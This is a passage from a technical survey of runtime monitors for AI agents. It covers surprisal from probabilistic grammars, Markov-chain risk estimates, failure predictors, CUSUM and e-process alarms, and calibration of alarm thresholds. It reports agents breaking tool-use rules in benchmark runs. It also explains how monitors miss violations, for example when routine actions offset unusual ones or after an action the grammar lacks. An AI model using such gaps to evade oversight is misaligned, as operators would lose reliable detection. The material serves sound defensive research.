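The derivative of Z with respect to θ_w is the prefix probability of *o r w*, and likewise for the other actions. Reverse-mode algorithmic differentiation, the technique used to train neural networks, computes all the derivatives together in at most four times as many operations as calculating Z. This helps most in natural language, where the next word could be any of thousands. Cho and colleagues' alphabets have 6 to 42 symbols, so scoring each extension separately may also be fast enough.

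### The cost on long agent runs

Pasti and colleagues timed their method on 500 sentences and all their prefixes, using a grammar with 35,016 rules and 448 nonterminals from 5,000 *Wall Street Journal* sentences. They report that scoring a prefix was about 2.9 times slower than ordinary parsing, although their fitted coefficients (30.9 and 12.1) suggest about 2.6. Finding the probabilities of all possible next words took about 1.2 times as long again.

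The time for a whole string grew roughly with the square of its length, so a run ten times as long would take about 100 times as much work in total and ten times as much for each new action. Another test used a grammar with more rules (72,712) but fewer alternatives at each point, and its input was sentences joined into one long string, which is closer to a long agent run. The time grew only with the length to the power 1.18 in that test, so a string ten times as long took about 15 times as long. An existing program based on Stolcke's algorithm had an exponent of 1.05.

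These tests measured speed on English text. They did not use agent logs or measure how well the scores identify bad runs. The speed results are still encouraging for agents, because a written procedure might have dozens of rules instead of tens of thousands, and the agent has to wait for a language model between actions anyway. The main risk is a highly ambiguous grammar combined with a run of many thousands of actions.

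The parser has to keep its table between actions, or it will repeat all the earlier work each time. It also has to keep the prefix probability from being rounded to zero. Runs generated from the ticket grammar average 1.27 bits of surprisal per action, so the probability falls below about 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁵ after roughly 850 actions. Standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds positive numbers that small to zero, and a monitor that stored the probability directly would then report an ordinary run as forbidden. Storing logarithms, or rescaling the numbers after every action, prevents this.

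If parsing is still too slow, the monitor can approximate the grammar with an *n-gram* model, which predicts each symbol from only the previous n − 1 symbols. At runtime, the monitor then only has to look up probabilities in a table. *Precise n-gram Probabilities from Stochastic Context-free Grammars* (Stolcke and Segal, 1994) gives a method for calculating these probabilities from the grammar. The method uses the expected number of times each short sequence occurs in a run, found by solving a set of linear equations.

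Like the last-activity automaton, the approximation does not track nesting. In the ticket grammar, a run contains 1.875 closes on average, of which 0.2625 are directly followed by another close. A model that uses only the previous symbol therefore assigns a probability of 0.2625 / 1.875 = 0.14 to a close after a close. It assigns this probability even to the second close in *o r c c*, which has probability zero under the full grammar.

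### Where the rule probabilities come from

People can write the rules from a policy, but the probabilities usually have to come from recorded runs. If every run has only one parse, they can be estimated by counting. Suppose the logs contain 1,000 items, of which 500 are a read and a write, 300 a read alone and 200 an inner ticket. The estimates for T are then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Estimates from finished ticket runs always give a tight grammar, because each run has one outermost ticket. There are therefore fewer inner tickets than tickets in total, so the average ticket contains less than one inner ticket. Probabilities set by hand may not give a tight grammar.

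Counting is harder if a run has several parses. Suppose the agent may also read a record twice to double-check it before writing, which adds the rule T → r r w. We then can't tell from the log whether the sequence *r r w* is one double-checked write or a read alone followed by an ordinary read and write.

The usual solution is *expectation–maximisation* (EM), which Stolcke adapts to his parser. It starts with guessed probabilities and gives each parse a share of the count in proportion to its probability. Suppose the guesses for T are 0.4 for *r w*, 0.3 for *r*, 0.1 for *r r w* and 0.2 for an inner ticket, and the probability of another item is 0.7, as before. The double-check parse has a weight of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and the other has 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.0588. EM therefore counts each *r r w* as 0.54 of a double check and 0.46 of the alternative. It then calculates new probabilities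 from these fractional counts and repeats both steps until the probabilities converge.

Each round of EM makes the recorded runs at least as probable as before, but EM can stop at a local optimum. Stolcke describes this as a serious problem for grammars with few constraints, where success depends on chance and on the initial guesses. One remedy is to mark in the data where some phrases begin and end, which restricts EM to parses consistent with the marks. An agent's log often contains such marks already. If each open and close has a ticket number, for example, the log shows which actions belong to which ticket. The marks also speed up parsing, because the parser can process each ticket separately.

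EM adjusts the probabilities of existing rules but doesn't add new ones, so training can't make the grammar accept a forbidden action such as writing again after a timeout. Runs like *o r w w c* therefore have no parse, and someone has to decide what to do with them. Discarding them removes the runs with timeouts, which may also differ from the rest in other ways.

### Permitted actions missing from the logs

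Counting gives a rule that never occurred in the logs a probability of zero, the same score as a forbidden action. If none of 1,000 recorded items is an inner ticket, the first customer who needs one will cause a false alarm.

*Smoothing* gives such rules a small positive probability. The simplest method adds one to each rule's count, which makes the probability of an inner ticket 1/1,003. An open directly after another open then has a probability of about 0.0007, or 10.5 bits of surprisal. Adding a half instead of one raises the surprisal to 11.5 bits. We can't tell from the data which is right. With no inner tickets in 1,000 items, the true rate could be nearly 0.3% (the 95% upper limit), which would give about 9 bits, or it could be far lower. An operator should therefore not treat the exact surprisal of a very rare action as a measurement.

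Smoothing should apply only to the probabilities of the rules already in the grammar, so that forbidden sequences keep a probability of zero. Adding a small amount to the probability of every possible next action, as n-gram models often do, would give the second write in *o r w w* a positive probability, and the monitor could no longer distinguish forbidden actions from rare ones.

Grammars also need less smoothing than n-gram models because they have fewer probabilities to estimate. The ticket grammar has three to estimate, one for B and two for T, since the last probability for each nonterminal follows from the others. Stolcke and Segal suggest calculating n-gram probabilities from a grammar to deal with sparse data.

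### When the grammar lacks a rule

A score of zero means only that the run is outside the grammar, which may be missing a permitted action. Suppose the ticket agent gets a new tool for adding notes, and nobody updates the grammar. The first note makes the prefix probability zero for the rest of the run, so the probability of each later action is 0/0. The monitor raises a false alarm on the note and then misses any violation later in the run because it can't score the remaining actions.

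Stolcke describes two ways to continue parsing after unexpected input. One is to add rules for it, including a category for unknown words. For the ticket agent, we could add T → u with probability 0.01, where u stands for any action the grammar doesn't mention, and reduce the other probabilities for T by 1%. A note directly after the first open then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, or 7.2 bits, and the parser can score the next action normally. As with smoothing, the 7.2 bits depend on our choice of 0.01.

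This rule doesn't help with a familiar action in the wrong place, such as the second write in *o r w w*. A rule T → w would let the parser continue, but it would also give the forbidden sequence a positive probability. A monitor can avoid this conflict by using a strict grammar to determine whether the run is still permitted and a tolerant one to supply scores after an unexpected action.

The other way is to let the parser look for valid pieces starting at any position. Stolcke gives the extra entries a forward probability of zero, so they don't affect the prefix probability. After a forbidden write, the parser can still recognise a complete inner ticket later in the run and calculate its probability. This can help a reviewer tell whether the agent took one unexpected step or abandoned the procedure.

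Even if no rule is missing, the probabilities can be wrong in a way that more data won't correct. A rule's probability does not depend on where its nonterminal occurs, so in the ticket grammar each further level of nesting adds the same 2.84 bits of surprisal. If real agents often open one inner ticket but almost never open a third level, the grammar gives deep nesting too high a probability and a single inner ticket too low a one. Using separate nonterminals for outer and inner tickets would correct this but leave fewer recorded examples for estimating each probability.

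## Estimating the chance of a later violation

The ticket grammar can't predict violations because it generates only permitted runs. After any viable prefix, it assigns zero probability to a later violation. Prefix probability and surprisal measure how unusual the past actions are. To estimate the chance of a later violation, a monitor needs a model of how the agent actually behaves, including its mistakes.

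### Risk in a Markov chain

The simplest such model is a *Markov chain*, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other one. The next state depends only on the current one. Suppose the ticket agent never nests tickets, and writes twice in a row only when the first write timed out. These probabilities are invented:

| Current state | Ready next | Read next | Timed out next | Closed next | Violated next |
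|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready (just opened the ticket or wrote successfully) | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Read (just read a record) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Timed out (the last write failed) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The *risk* of a state is the probability that a run in that state ever reaches "violated". It is 1 for "violated" and 0 for "closed". For every other state, it is the average of the next states' risks, weighted by the transition probabilities. If x, y and z are the risks of "ready", "read" and "timed out", then

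x = 0.7y

y = 0.5x + 0.2y + 0.1z

z = 0.5y + 0.4.

Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives 0.4y = 0.04. The risks are therefore 0.07 for "ready", 0.10 for "read" and 0.45 for "timed out". Computer scientists call this a *reachability* calculation.

A more probable prefix can have a higher risk. About 7% of runs begin with an open, a read and a write that times out, and the risk after this prefix is 0.45. The long routine ticket with 20 reads and 20 successful writes has a tiny prefix probability, but its risk is only 0.07, the same as when the agent had just opened the ticket.

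We can also calculate the risk within a limited number of actions. We start with a risk of 1 for "violated" and 0 for every other state, then apply the equations once per action. For "timed out", the risk within three actions is 0.42, close to the 0.45 with no limit. For "ready", it is 0.028, less than half of the 0.07 with no limit, because most violations from there take more than three actions.

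### Learning the chain from an agent's runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) uses reachability to warn household robots and self-driving cars before they break a safety rule. Earlier versions had the name Pro2Guard, and the results below come from the latest version, published in 2026.

In one ProbGuard example, a robot must not leave the kitchen for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on. A developer expresses the rule with three yes-or-no *predicates*: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each of the eight combinations of answers is a state, except those the developer excludes as impossible. If a rule has a deadline, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state. For example, a car that must move off within 10 seconds of a green light gets a countdown of 100 control cycles.

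ProbGuard then counts transitions in recorded runs. In the stove example, 31 of the 184 transitions from "stove off, robot in kitchen" turned the stove on, which gives a probability of 16.8%. For household tasks, it smooths the estimates by adding one to the count of every transition the developer considers possible. With this smoothing, if the ticket agent had timed out five times and never written again, the estimated probability of a second write would be 1/8 rather than zero.

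During a run, ProbGuard determines the current state, finds the probability of staying safe from there, and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold. A higher threshold therefore makes the monitor stricter. In the ticket chain, it would intervene only after a timeout if the threshold were 0.8, but as soon as the agent opened a ticket if the threshold were 0.95, since the probability of staying safe is then 0.93.

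The intervention can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt. The warning includes the rule, the current state and the risky transition, and the agent then reconsiders its plan. Wang and Wei tested both on household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o mini:

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
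| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn and reconsider | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Without a monitor, the two shares add up to 100%, so apparently every run either completed its task safely or became unsafe. If so, the strictest stopping rule eliminated most of the unsafe runs but also more than four fifths of the safe ones. Warnings gave a better trade-off, with about as many completed tasks as stopping at 0.3 and half as many unsafe runs. However, a warning only works if the agent acts on it, and one run in seven still became unsafe.

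The driving tests used Apollo, a driving system that doesn't contain a language model. ProbGuard warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. Wang and Wei report warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but this figure is for a threshold of 0.7, at which the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 75%. At 0.3, there were no false alarms, and the average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across the scenarios and was under a second in three of them. The monitor takes about 0.1 seconds to calculate the risk, so a warning 0.01 seconds ahead is useless.

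For household agents, solving the chain takes about 430 milliseconds per decision. ProbGuard avoids most of this delay by calculating every state's risk in advance. Looking up the result then takes 5 to 8 milliseconds for small chains and less than 50 for a chain with 32 states.

Wang and Wei also guarantee that, with enough runs, the calculated probability of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true one, with 95% confidence. This takes between 185 and 1,016 runs for driving. For household tasks, where they want a stronger guarantee that covers all states and transitions together, it takes from 530 to about 100,000. They used 30 runs per scenario or task, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any of the results above. An error of 0.1 would also be larger than the risk of an ordinary ticket run.

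The guarantee assumes that the future depends only on the current combination of predicates, and recording more runs would not correct the estimates if this is false. Suppose the ticket agent always reads again after its first timeout but repeats the write without reading after its second. The chain above has one state for both situations, so it would overestimate the risk after the first timeout and underestimate it after the second. Adding the number of timeouts to the state would solve this, but would leave fewer observations per state.

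### When the monitor is unsure of the facts

So far, the run's current state has been certain. Suppose instead that the write tool returns an ambiguous message, and a classifier gives a 0.2 probability that the write timed out. The risk is then the probability-weighted average of the two possible states' risks, 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.07, or about 0.15.

When several facts are uncertain, the chance of a violation depends on how they are related, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use an upper bound that holds for any correlation. In their example of two possibly sensitive messages, the bound is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70, which is the true probability that at least one is sensitive if the two are never sensitive together. The method is *sound* because the true probability can't exceed the bound if the classifier's individual probabilities are right.

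Assuming independence can be a worse mistake when an action breaks a rule only if two facts are both true. If the call broke the rule only when both messages were sensitive, assuming independence would give a violation probability of 0.11, but the true value could be as high as 0.25. A monitor with a limit of 0.2 could therefore allow a call it should have blocked.

For more facts, a program can treat the probability of each combination as an unknown and search for the values that make a violation most likely while matching the classifier's individual probabilities. This is a linear programming problem, but the number of combinations doubles with each added fact, so 20 facts produce more than a million unknowns.

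Solko-Breslin and colleagues' bound applies to the call the agent is about to make, whereas reachability concerns actions it hasn't proposed yet. The bound also doesn't correct for a classifier's errors. If the true probability that the first message is sensitive is 0.8, then 0.70 is too low.

### Learning from final outcomes

Unlike ProbGuard, which needs someone to define an unsafe state, PrefixGuard needs only a record of which runs failed at their task. It predicts task failure rather than violations. In the September 2026 version, Huang and colleagues trained it on runs from 17 agent programs and 39 language models.

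The operator first chooses a *warning horizon*, H, measured in steps. A prefix counts as a positive example if the run failed and had at most H steps left. All other prefixes are negative, including every prefix of a successful run. In a failed run of 20 steps with H = 3, the prefixes ending at steps 17 to 20 are positive and the first 16 are negative, even if the mistake that caused the failure was at step 5. With an unlimited horizon, every prefix of a failed run is positive.

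The predictor is a *gated recurrent unit* (GRU), a small neural network that keeps a fixed-size summary of the run. After each step, it updates the summary using the probabilities of PrefixGuard's learned event labels, which come from the StepView records. Because the summary reflects earlier steps, the same event can lead to a high predicted risk after one history and a low one after another.

Huang and colleagues used split-conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from the scores of past successful runs, to target a false-alarm rate of about 10% on successful runs. Averaged over the horizons, PrefixGuard warned before the last step in 56.1% of failed runs on WebArena and 93.0% on τ²-Bench, with the other two benchmarks in between. The false-alarm rate on τ²-Bench was 10.8% to 13.1%, slightly above the target.

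Lead is the share of a failed run that remains at the first alarm, with missed failures counted as zero. PrefixGuard's average lead ranged from 0.15 to 0.39 across benchmarks, compared with 0.03 to 0.12 for four older methods from process mining and log analysis. With a longer horizon, PrefixGuard warns earlier but may miss more failures. On τ²-Bench, it caught 99.7% of failures with a lead of 0.17 when the horizon was 3, and 87.8% with a lead of 0.55 when the horizon was unlimited.

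One of the older methods, which only compares counts of actions with those in successful runs, caught every failed run on three benchmarks with fewer than 10% false alarms. However, it gave only one to three steps of warning (a lead of 0.04 to 0.08). The last few steps of these logs may contain clear signs of the outcome, which could explain how such a simple method achieved perfect recall and would also help PrefixGuard at short horizons.

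Huang and colleagues also asked a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to estimate the probability that a run would fail within three steps. Its AUPRC was 0.45 on WebArena, 0.40 on τ²-Bench, 0.08 on SkillsBench and 0.11 on TerminalBench, compared with between 0.56 and 0.84 for PrefixGuard. On SkillsBench, 8.7% of prefixes are positive, so the language model did no better than random guessing. The comparison is slightly unfair to the language model, which had no training examples and had to estimate how soon each run would end. It also scored only 200 prefixes per benchmark, and only about 17 of those on SkillsBench would be positive.

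To make the warnings easier to inspect, Huang and colleagues built finite automata from the same event labels by merging prefixes with similar failure rates. The automata had 5 to 32 states on average and kept 91% of the GRU's AUPRC. An engineer can follow a run through the states and find where it diverged from a successful one.

The automaton is less reliable as an alarm. On WebArena, it never raised one when false alarms were limited to 10%. Even an alarm on its riskiest state alone would have exceeded that limit, because between 11% and 46% of the successful calibration runs passed through that state. The GRU's scores vary almost continuously, so a threshold can be set between them.

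### Failed tasks and broken rules

A written rule can add information to the automaton's estimates. For τ²-Bench, Huang and colleagues used a rule close to the ticket agent's, requiring a read between any two writes. In one state of the automaton, the risk of failure within three steps was 13.8%. Splitting that state by the rule's status gave risks of 9.8% if the agent was ready to write, 15.8% if it had to read first, and 30.8% if it had already broken the rule.

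They also used reachability in the chain to calculate that 15.2% of runs would break the rule, and 16.1% of the test runs did. However, the "writes" in this rule are learned event labels. In one supposed violation, the two events labeled as writes were rebooting a phone and checking whether it could send picture messages.

For a more meaningful test, Huang and colleagues wrote five rules about the actual tool calls in 359 retail runs, such as which orders an agent may cancel and where it may send a refund. Agents broke at least one rule in 21 of the 265 runs that the benchmark had scored as successes and in 19 of the 94 it had scored as failures. The other 75 failures had no detected violation.

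The difference is clearest in two runs of one task. A customer wanted to exchange some boots and return other items from the same order, and preferred the exchange if only one was possible. The shop's software accepts only one such request per order. One agent made the return first and the other made the exchange first, and the software rejected each agent's second request. Both agents broke the rule by attempting that request, but only the run that completed the exchange counted as a success.

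Not all 21 violations had consequences. The agent broke a rule without the software rejecting a call in only five of these runs. The five rules also came from inspecting the 94 failures, so they may cover the faults in those runs better than other faults. A monitor trained on task outcomes would still learn from all 21 runs as examples of good behaviour. A company that wants refunds to go to the right account needs labels for violations as well as for failed tasks.

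### Warnings in the first few steps

On τ²-Bench with an unlimited horizon, PrefixGuard's average lead time is more than half the length of the run. It is not obvious what a monitor could detect so early.

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded a language model's internal activations after each action and used a simple linear classifier, called a *probe*, to predict from them whether the run would fail. They tested three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on a crafting game called TextCraft and a simulated shop called WebShop.

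Scorers that used only visible behaviour were barely better than chance in the first round. They became informative around the third or fourth round, by which time more than a third of the runs had ended. On TextCraft, the probes for the two Qwen models already had AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 in the first round. The signal came later on WebShop, where the AUROC of the probe for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 in the third.

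Ruan and colleagues then stopped runs that looked likely to fail, aiming to let 95% of the successful ones finish. With Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, the probe saved 41.6% of the generated tokens, compared with 9.9% for the visible-behaviour scorer. Probes require the model's activations, which companies that sell access to a model generally don't provide.

Early actions may still contain useful evidence despite this result. The visible-behaviour scorer used five easily computed features, such as the length of the output and the number of earlier error messages, and ignored what the agent was trying to do. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), a study of agents that receive unreliable tool results, found that visible features of the first tool call predicted later failure. These included how many words the question, the search query and the result had in common.

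A more serious problem is that a monitor may be detecting hard tasks instead of bad runs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two coding tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a risk of 0.1 and every run of the second a risk of 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.90 without observing any actions, but it can't distinguish good runs from bad ones within either task.

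When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared only runs of the same task by the same model, early predictors, including probes of internal activations on coding tasks, had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.55, where 0.50 is chance. On one set of SWE-agent runs, the AUROC rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. On another set of 67,074 coding runs, it stayed at chance throughout. They estimate that stopping runs early would increase the number of tasks solved on a fixed budget only if the AUROC within tasks reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

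Ruan and colleagues' AUROCs compare runs across tasks, so some of the early signal may reflect task difficulty. They kept the test tasks out of the training data, but a probe could still learn to recognize hard tasks. PrefixGuard is more exposed to this problem because every task in its test set also appears in its training set. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that on τ²-Bench, the failure rate of a task's other runs alone predicted failure with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.90.

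Knowing that a task is hard can help an operator decide which runs a person should watch, but it is a poor reason to stop a particular run. Task difficulty affects ProbGuard less on household tasks because it learns a separate chain for each task, so the differences in risk come from what the agent has done. But someone has to run every new task 30 times before the monitor can start.

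## Setting the alarm threshold

A fixed cut-off on the prefix probability doesn't work as an alarm threshold, because the probability falls as a run gets longer. In the ticket grammar, each action after the first open has an expected surprisal of about 1.4 bits (1.47 after a read, 1.39 after anything else), so an ordinary run of 50 actions has a prefix probability near 2⁻⁷⁰. A cut-off that allows such a run would also let the agent open 25 tickets in a row, which has a total surprisal of 68 bits. Catching four opens in a row, at 8.5 bits, would require a cut-off so strict that it also flagged a routine ticket at its sixth write.

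### Four scores that allow for length

Four common scores avoid this problem, and each is good at finding a different kind of anomaly:

| Score | Finds early | Finds late or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single surprisal | One very rare action | A series of mildly unusual actions |
| Average over the last few actions | A sustained unusual stretch | One rare action, or anything before the window fills |
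| Total surprisal minus its expected value | A run that is unusual from the start | A change after a long routine stretch |
| Cumulative sum (CUSUM) | A lasting change that starts partway through | One mildly unusual action |

A threshold on a run's largest surprisal cannot catch nested opens without also flagging many ordinary runs. Each nested open has a surprisal of 2.84 bits, less than the 3.15 bits for closing a ticket directly after a read, which ordinary agents often do. Longer runs are also more likely to include a rare action. If each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, 5% of 50-action runs and 39% of 500-action runs will trigger an alarm.

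An average smooths out single rare actions but reacts more slowly. Suppose the threshold is an average of 2.2 bits, and the ticket agent switches from ordinary work to opening tickets one inside another. A window of ten actions triggers the alarm at the sixth open. A window of five triggers it at the third, but the five-action average fluctuates about 1.4 times as much on ordinary runs. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which monitors long dialogues, mainly uses a window of 20 turns and computes no score until the window is full. Ticket runs average 9.4 actions, so most would end before a window of 20 filled.

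Subtracting the expected surprisal corrects for how predictable the agent normally is at each point. A surprisal of 4 bits is ordinary where the agent chooses among 16 equally likely actions. It is much more unusual where the agent takes one particular action 15 times out of 16, because the expected surprisal there is only 0.34 bits.

But if we add up these differences over the whole run, routine work offsets later nested opens. Each read followed by a write lowers the ticket agent's total by 1.35 bits, and each nested open raises it by 1.45. After 20 of these read-write pairs, the agent could open 18 nested tickets before the total returned to zero.

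CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, prevents this by never letting the total fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k).

Here xₜ is the surprisal minus its expected value, and k is a small allowance for ordinary fluctuations. With k = 0 and an alarm at 4 bits, the third nested open triggers the alarm however much routine work came before. With k = 0.5, the alarm takes five opens to trigger, but ordinary runs cause fewer false alarms. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) explains that CUSUM is equivalent to trying every possible starting point and keeping the largest total. The last time the sum was zero is also an estimate of when the change began, so a reviewer can start looking there.

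If we know the distributions before and after the change, we can use the logarithm of their ratio as xₜ. When false alarms are rare, CUSUM then has close to the shortest worst-case delay of any detector with the same false-alarm rate. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies this classical result to language models. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUM on surprisal to monitor agents that call tools.

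All four scores detect only excess surprisal, so they miss an agent that is too predictable. An agent stuck in a loop of reads and writes has about 0.67 bits less surprisal per action than expected. A second CUSUM with the sign of xₜ reversed would catch it.

### Comparing two models of the agent

If we can describe the bad behaviour, we can test for it directly. Immediately after opening a ticket, the ticket agent normally opens another with probability 0.14. Suppose a runaway agent does so with probability 0.7, and splits the remaining 0.3 between reading and closing in the usual proportions. The two agents otherwise behave identically.

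Let P(u) be the probability that an acceptable run begins with the prefix u, and Q(u) the probability that a runaway run does. (Some runaway runs never end, and Q counts those too.) The *likelihood ratio* is Q(u) / P(u):

| Prefix | P | Q | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| o o | 0.14 | 0.7 | 5 |
| o o o | 0.0196 | 0.49 | 25 |
| o o o o | 0.0027 | 0.343 | 125 |

Each nested open multiplies the ratio by 5. A read or close directly after an open multiplies it by 0.3 / 0.86, or about 0.35.

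On acceptable runs, these gains and losses balance. After an open, the expected multiplier is 0.14 × 5 + 0.86 × 0.35 = 1. In general, a next action a with probability P(a|u) on an acceptable run multiplies the ratio by Q(a|u) / P(a|u). The expected multiplier is the sum of P(a|u) × Q(a|u) / P(a|u) over the possible actions, including the end of the run. P(a|u) cancels, leaving the sum of Q(a|u), which is at most 1. The ratio starts at 1, so its expected value on acceptable runs is at most 1 whenever we stop, which is the defining property of an *e-process*.

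The monitor raises an alarm when the ratio Q(u) / P(u) first reaches 1/α. At most a share α of acceptable runs trigger an alarm under this rule. At each prefix u where a first alarm can happen, Q(u) / P(u) is at least 1/α, so P(u) is at most α × Q(u). No run can have its first alarm at two different prefixes, so the values of Q(u) across these prefixes add up to at most 1. The values of P(u) therefore add up to at most α, and their sum is the probability that an acceptable run ever triggers an alarm.

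For α = 0.01 the limit is 100, which the ticket agent crosses at the third nested open. Only 0.27% of acceptable runs begin this way. A few others reach 100 later, but the total share of acceptable runs that reach it is still well below 1%.

*Ville's inequality*, from 1939, extends this bound to every e-process. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) traces the likelihood ratio back to Wald's sequential test of 1945 and contrasts e-processes with ordinary p-values. If we recalculate a p-value after every observation and stop when it looks significant, we are certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. With an e-process, the monitor can check after every action without raising the false-alarm rate above α.

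The likelihood ratio is also the fastest-growing e-process when Q is right. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows that for a high threshold b, the expected detection time is roughly log b divided by the average increase in the log of the ratio. For the runaway agent, that increase is 1.17 bits per action taken directly after an open. Reaching a threshold of 100 (6.64 bits) therefore takes about six such actions on average, more than the minimum of three because the agent sometimes reads or closes instead.

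The ratio is much less useful if the agent goes wrong in a way that Q doesn't describe. For example, writing to the wrong customer's record leaves the ratio unchanged. One remedy is to average the ratios for several kinds of bad behaviour, since Polson and colleagues show that an average of e-processes is also an e-process. However, averaging delays the alarm. If ten models are weighted equally and only the runaway model fits, its ratio has to reach about 1,000 for the average to reach 100, which takes five nested opens instead of three.

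Averaging also helps detect agents that follow the procedure at first and deviate later. Suppose an agent opens three tickets and reads directly after opening each one. The ratio falls to 0.04, and it then takes five nested opens to raise it to 100. CUSUM would reset the ratio to 1, but a score that can reset is no longer an e-process, so a limit of 1/α no longer guarantees a false alarm probability of at most α. Averaging over possible starting times, with weights that add up to 1, keeps that guarantee.

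The bound of α requires P to describe acceptable runs correctly, which is a demanding condition for an agent.

### Calibrating on acceptable runs

We can also set the threshold from recorded acceptable runs without knowing their distribution. This method, *conformal calibration*, works with any score, including the four above. We find the highest score in each acceptable run that we did not use to train the monitor, then sort these maximums in ascending order. For a false-alarm rate of 5% with 199 runs, the threshold is the 190th value.

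This works because a new acceptable run's maximum, ranked with the 199 recorded ones, is equally likely to take any of the 200 places. It exceeds the 190th recorded score only if it takes one of the top ten places, which has a probability of 10/200. In general, for n recorded runs and a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the recorded score whose rank, counting from the lowest, is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. If no scores are tied, the false-alarm rate falls short of the target by less than 1/(n + 1), as *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) notes for robot control.

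We need to set the threshold from each run's maximum score because a single score above the threshold triggers an alarm. If we instead set it so that 5% of the steps in acceptable runs exceeded it, and the steps were independent, 92% of acceptable 50-step runs would trigger an alarm.

*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on monitoring image generators, also describes a stricter alternative that divides the 5% target equally among the steps. For 50 steps, this allows 0.1% per step and requires at least 999 calibration runs, compared with 19 for the maximum method. With fewer than 999, the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm.

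The guarantee holds only on average over the possible sets of calibration runs. With 199 runs, an operator's actual false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so an unlucky operator could have a rate of 7% or 8% without knowing it.

The guarantee also requires new acceptable runs to be *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Actions within a run can depend on each other in any way, but the runs must come from the same conditions. As with learned automata, a new language model, tool or kind of request breaks this assumption. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) also lists changes to the retrieval system and refusal policy. If such a change raises the scores of acceptable runs, false alarms increase because the threshold stays the same.

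Changing the tasks has the same effect. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a robot monitor on familiar tasks and uses it on new ones, where the guarantee holds only approximately. In its experiments, the scores of successful runs stayed similar on the new tasks. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) argues, however, that rules tuned on one set of problems are unlikely to work on others, so it uses an e-process with no calibration data. Its guarantee covers only whether the monitored signal drifts upward, not whether the signal is a good one.

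Mistakes in the calibration data can also make the threshold too high. If ten of the 199 supposedly acceptable runs were bad and had the ten highest scores, the threshold would be the lowest of those ten. The monitor would then raise almost no false alarms and miss most bad runs.

Tied scores cause a smaller problem, since a threshold can't separate them. When Huang and colleagues first tested the finite automaton version of PrefixGuard, they meant to set the threshold slightly above the tied scores. The difference was too small for 32-bit numbers to represent, so the tied scores triggered alarms, which inflated both the false-alarm rate and the share of failures caught. With 64-bit numbers, 25 of the 48 trained versions raised no alarms.

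### E-valuator

*E-valuator*, by Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), combines a likelihood ratio with calibration on recorded runs. It starts from a *verifier*, a model that scores the run after each step, usually by estimating the probability that the agent will reach the right answer. A run is acceptable if it reaches the right answer, so E-valuator predicts failed tasks rather than violations of the permitted procedure.

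First, half of the calibration runs provide an estimate of the ratio. For each step number, a logistic regression uses all the verifier's scores so far to estimate the probability g that the run will succeed. If π is the share of runs that succeed, Bayes' rule gives the ratio

M = (1 − g) / g × π / (1 − π).

Suppose 60% of runs succeed and g is 0.2 after the third step. Then M = 4 × 1.5 = 6, so the scores so far are six times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one.

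An estimated ratio is only approximately an e-process, so an alarm at 1/α doesn't guarantee that the false-alarm rate stays within α. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore take the maximum of M in each successful run from the other half of the data and set the threshold from these maxima. They use a stricter rank than the one above, chosen so that the false-alarm rate stays within its limit for all but a small share δ of possible calibration sets. With 199 runs, a 5% limit and δ = 5%, the threshold moves from the 190th smallest maximum to the 195th.

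This requires more data than the simpler rank rule. Setting the limit to 0.9α and δ to 0.1α keeps the overall false-alarm rate below α. For a 1% rate, the second half of the data must then contain at least 765 successful runs, or the threshold is infinite. The rank rule needs 99 runs for the same rate.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six datasets with three agents. AUC is the AUROC of the verifier's scores:

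| Dataset | Task | Agent | Verifier | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical questions | OctoTools | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.700 |
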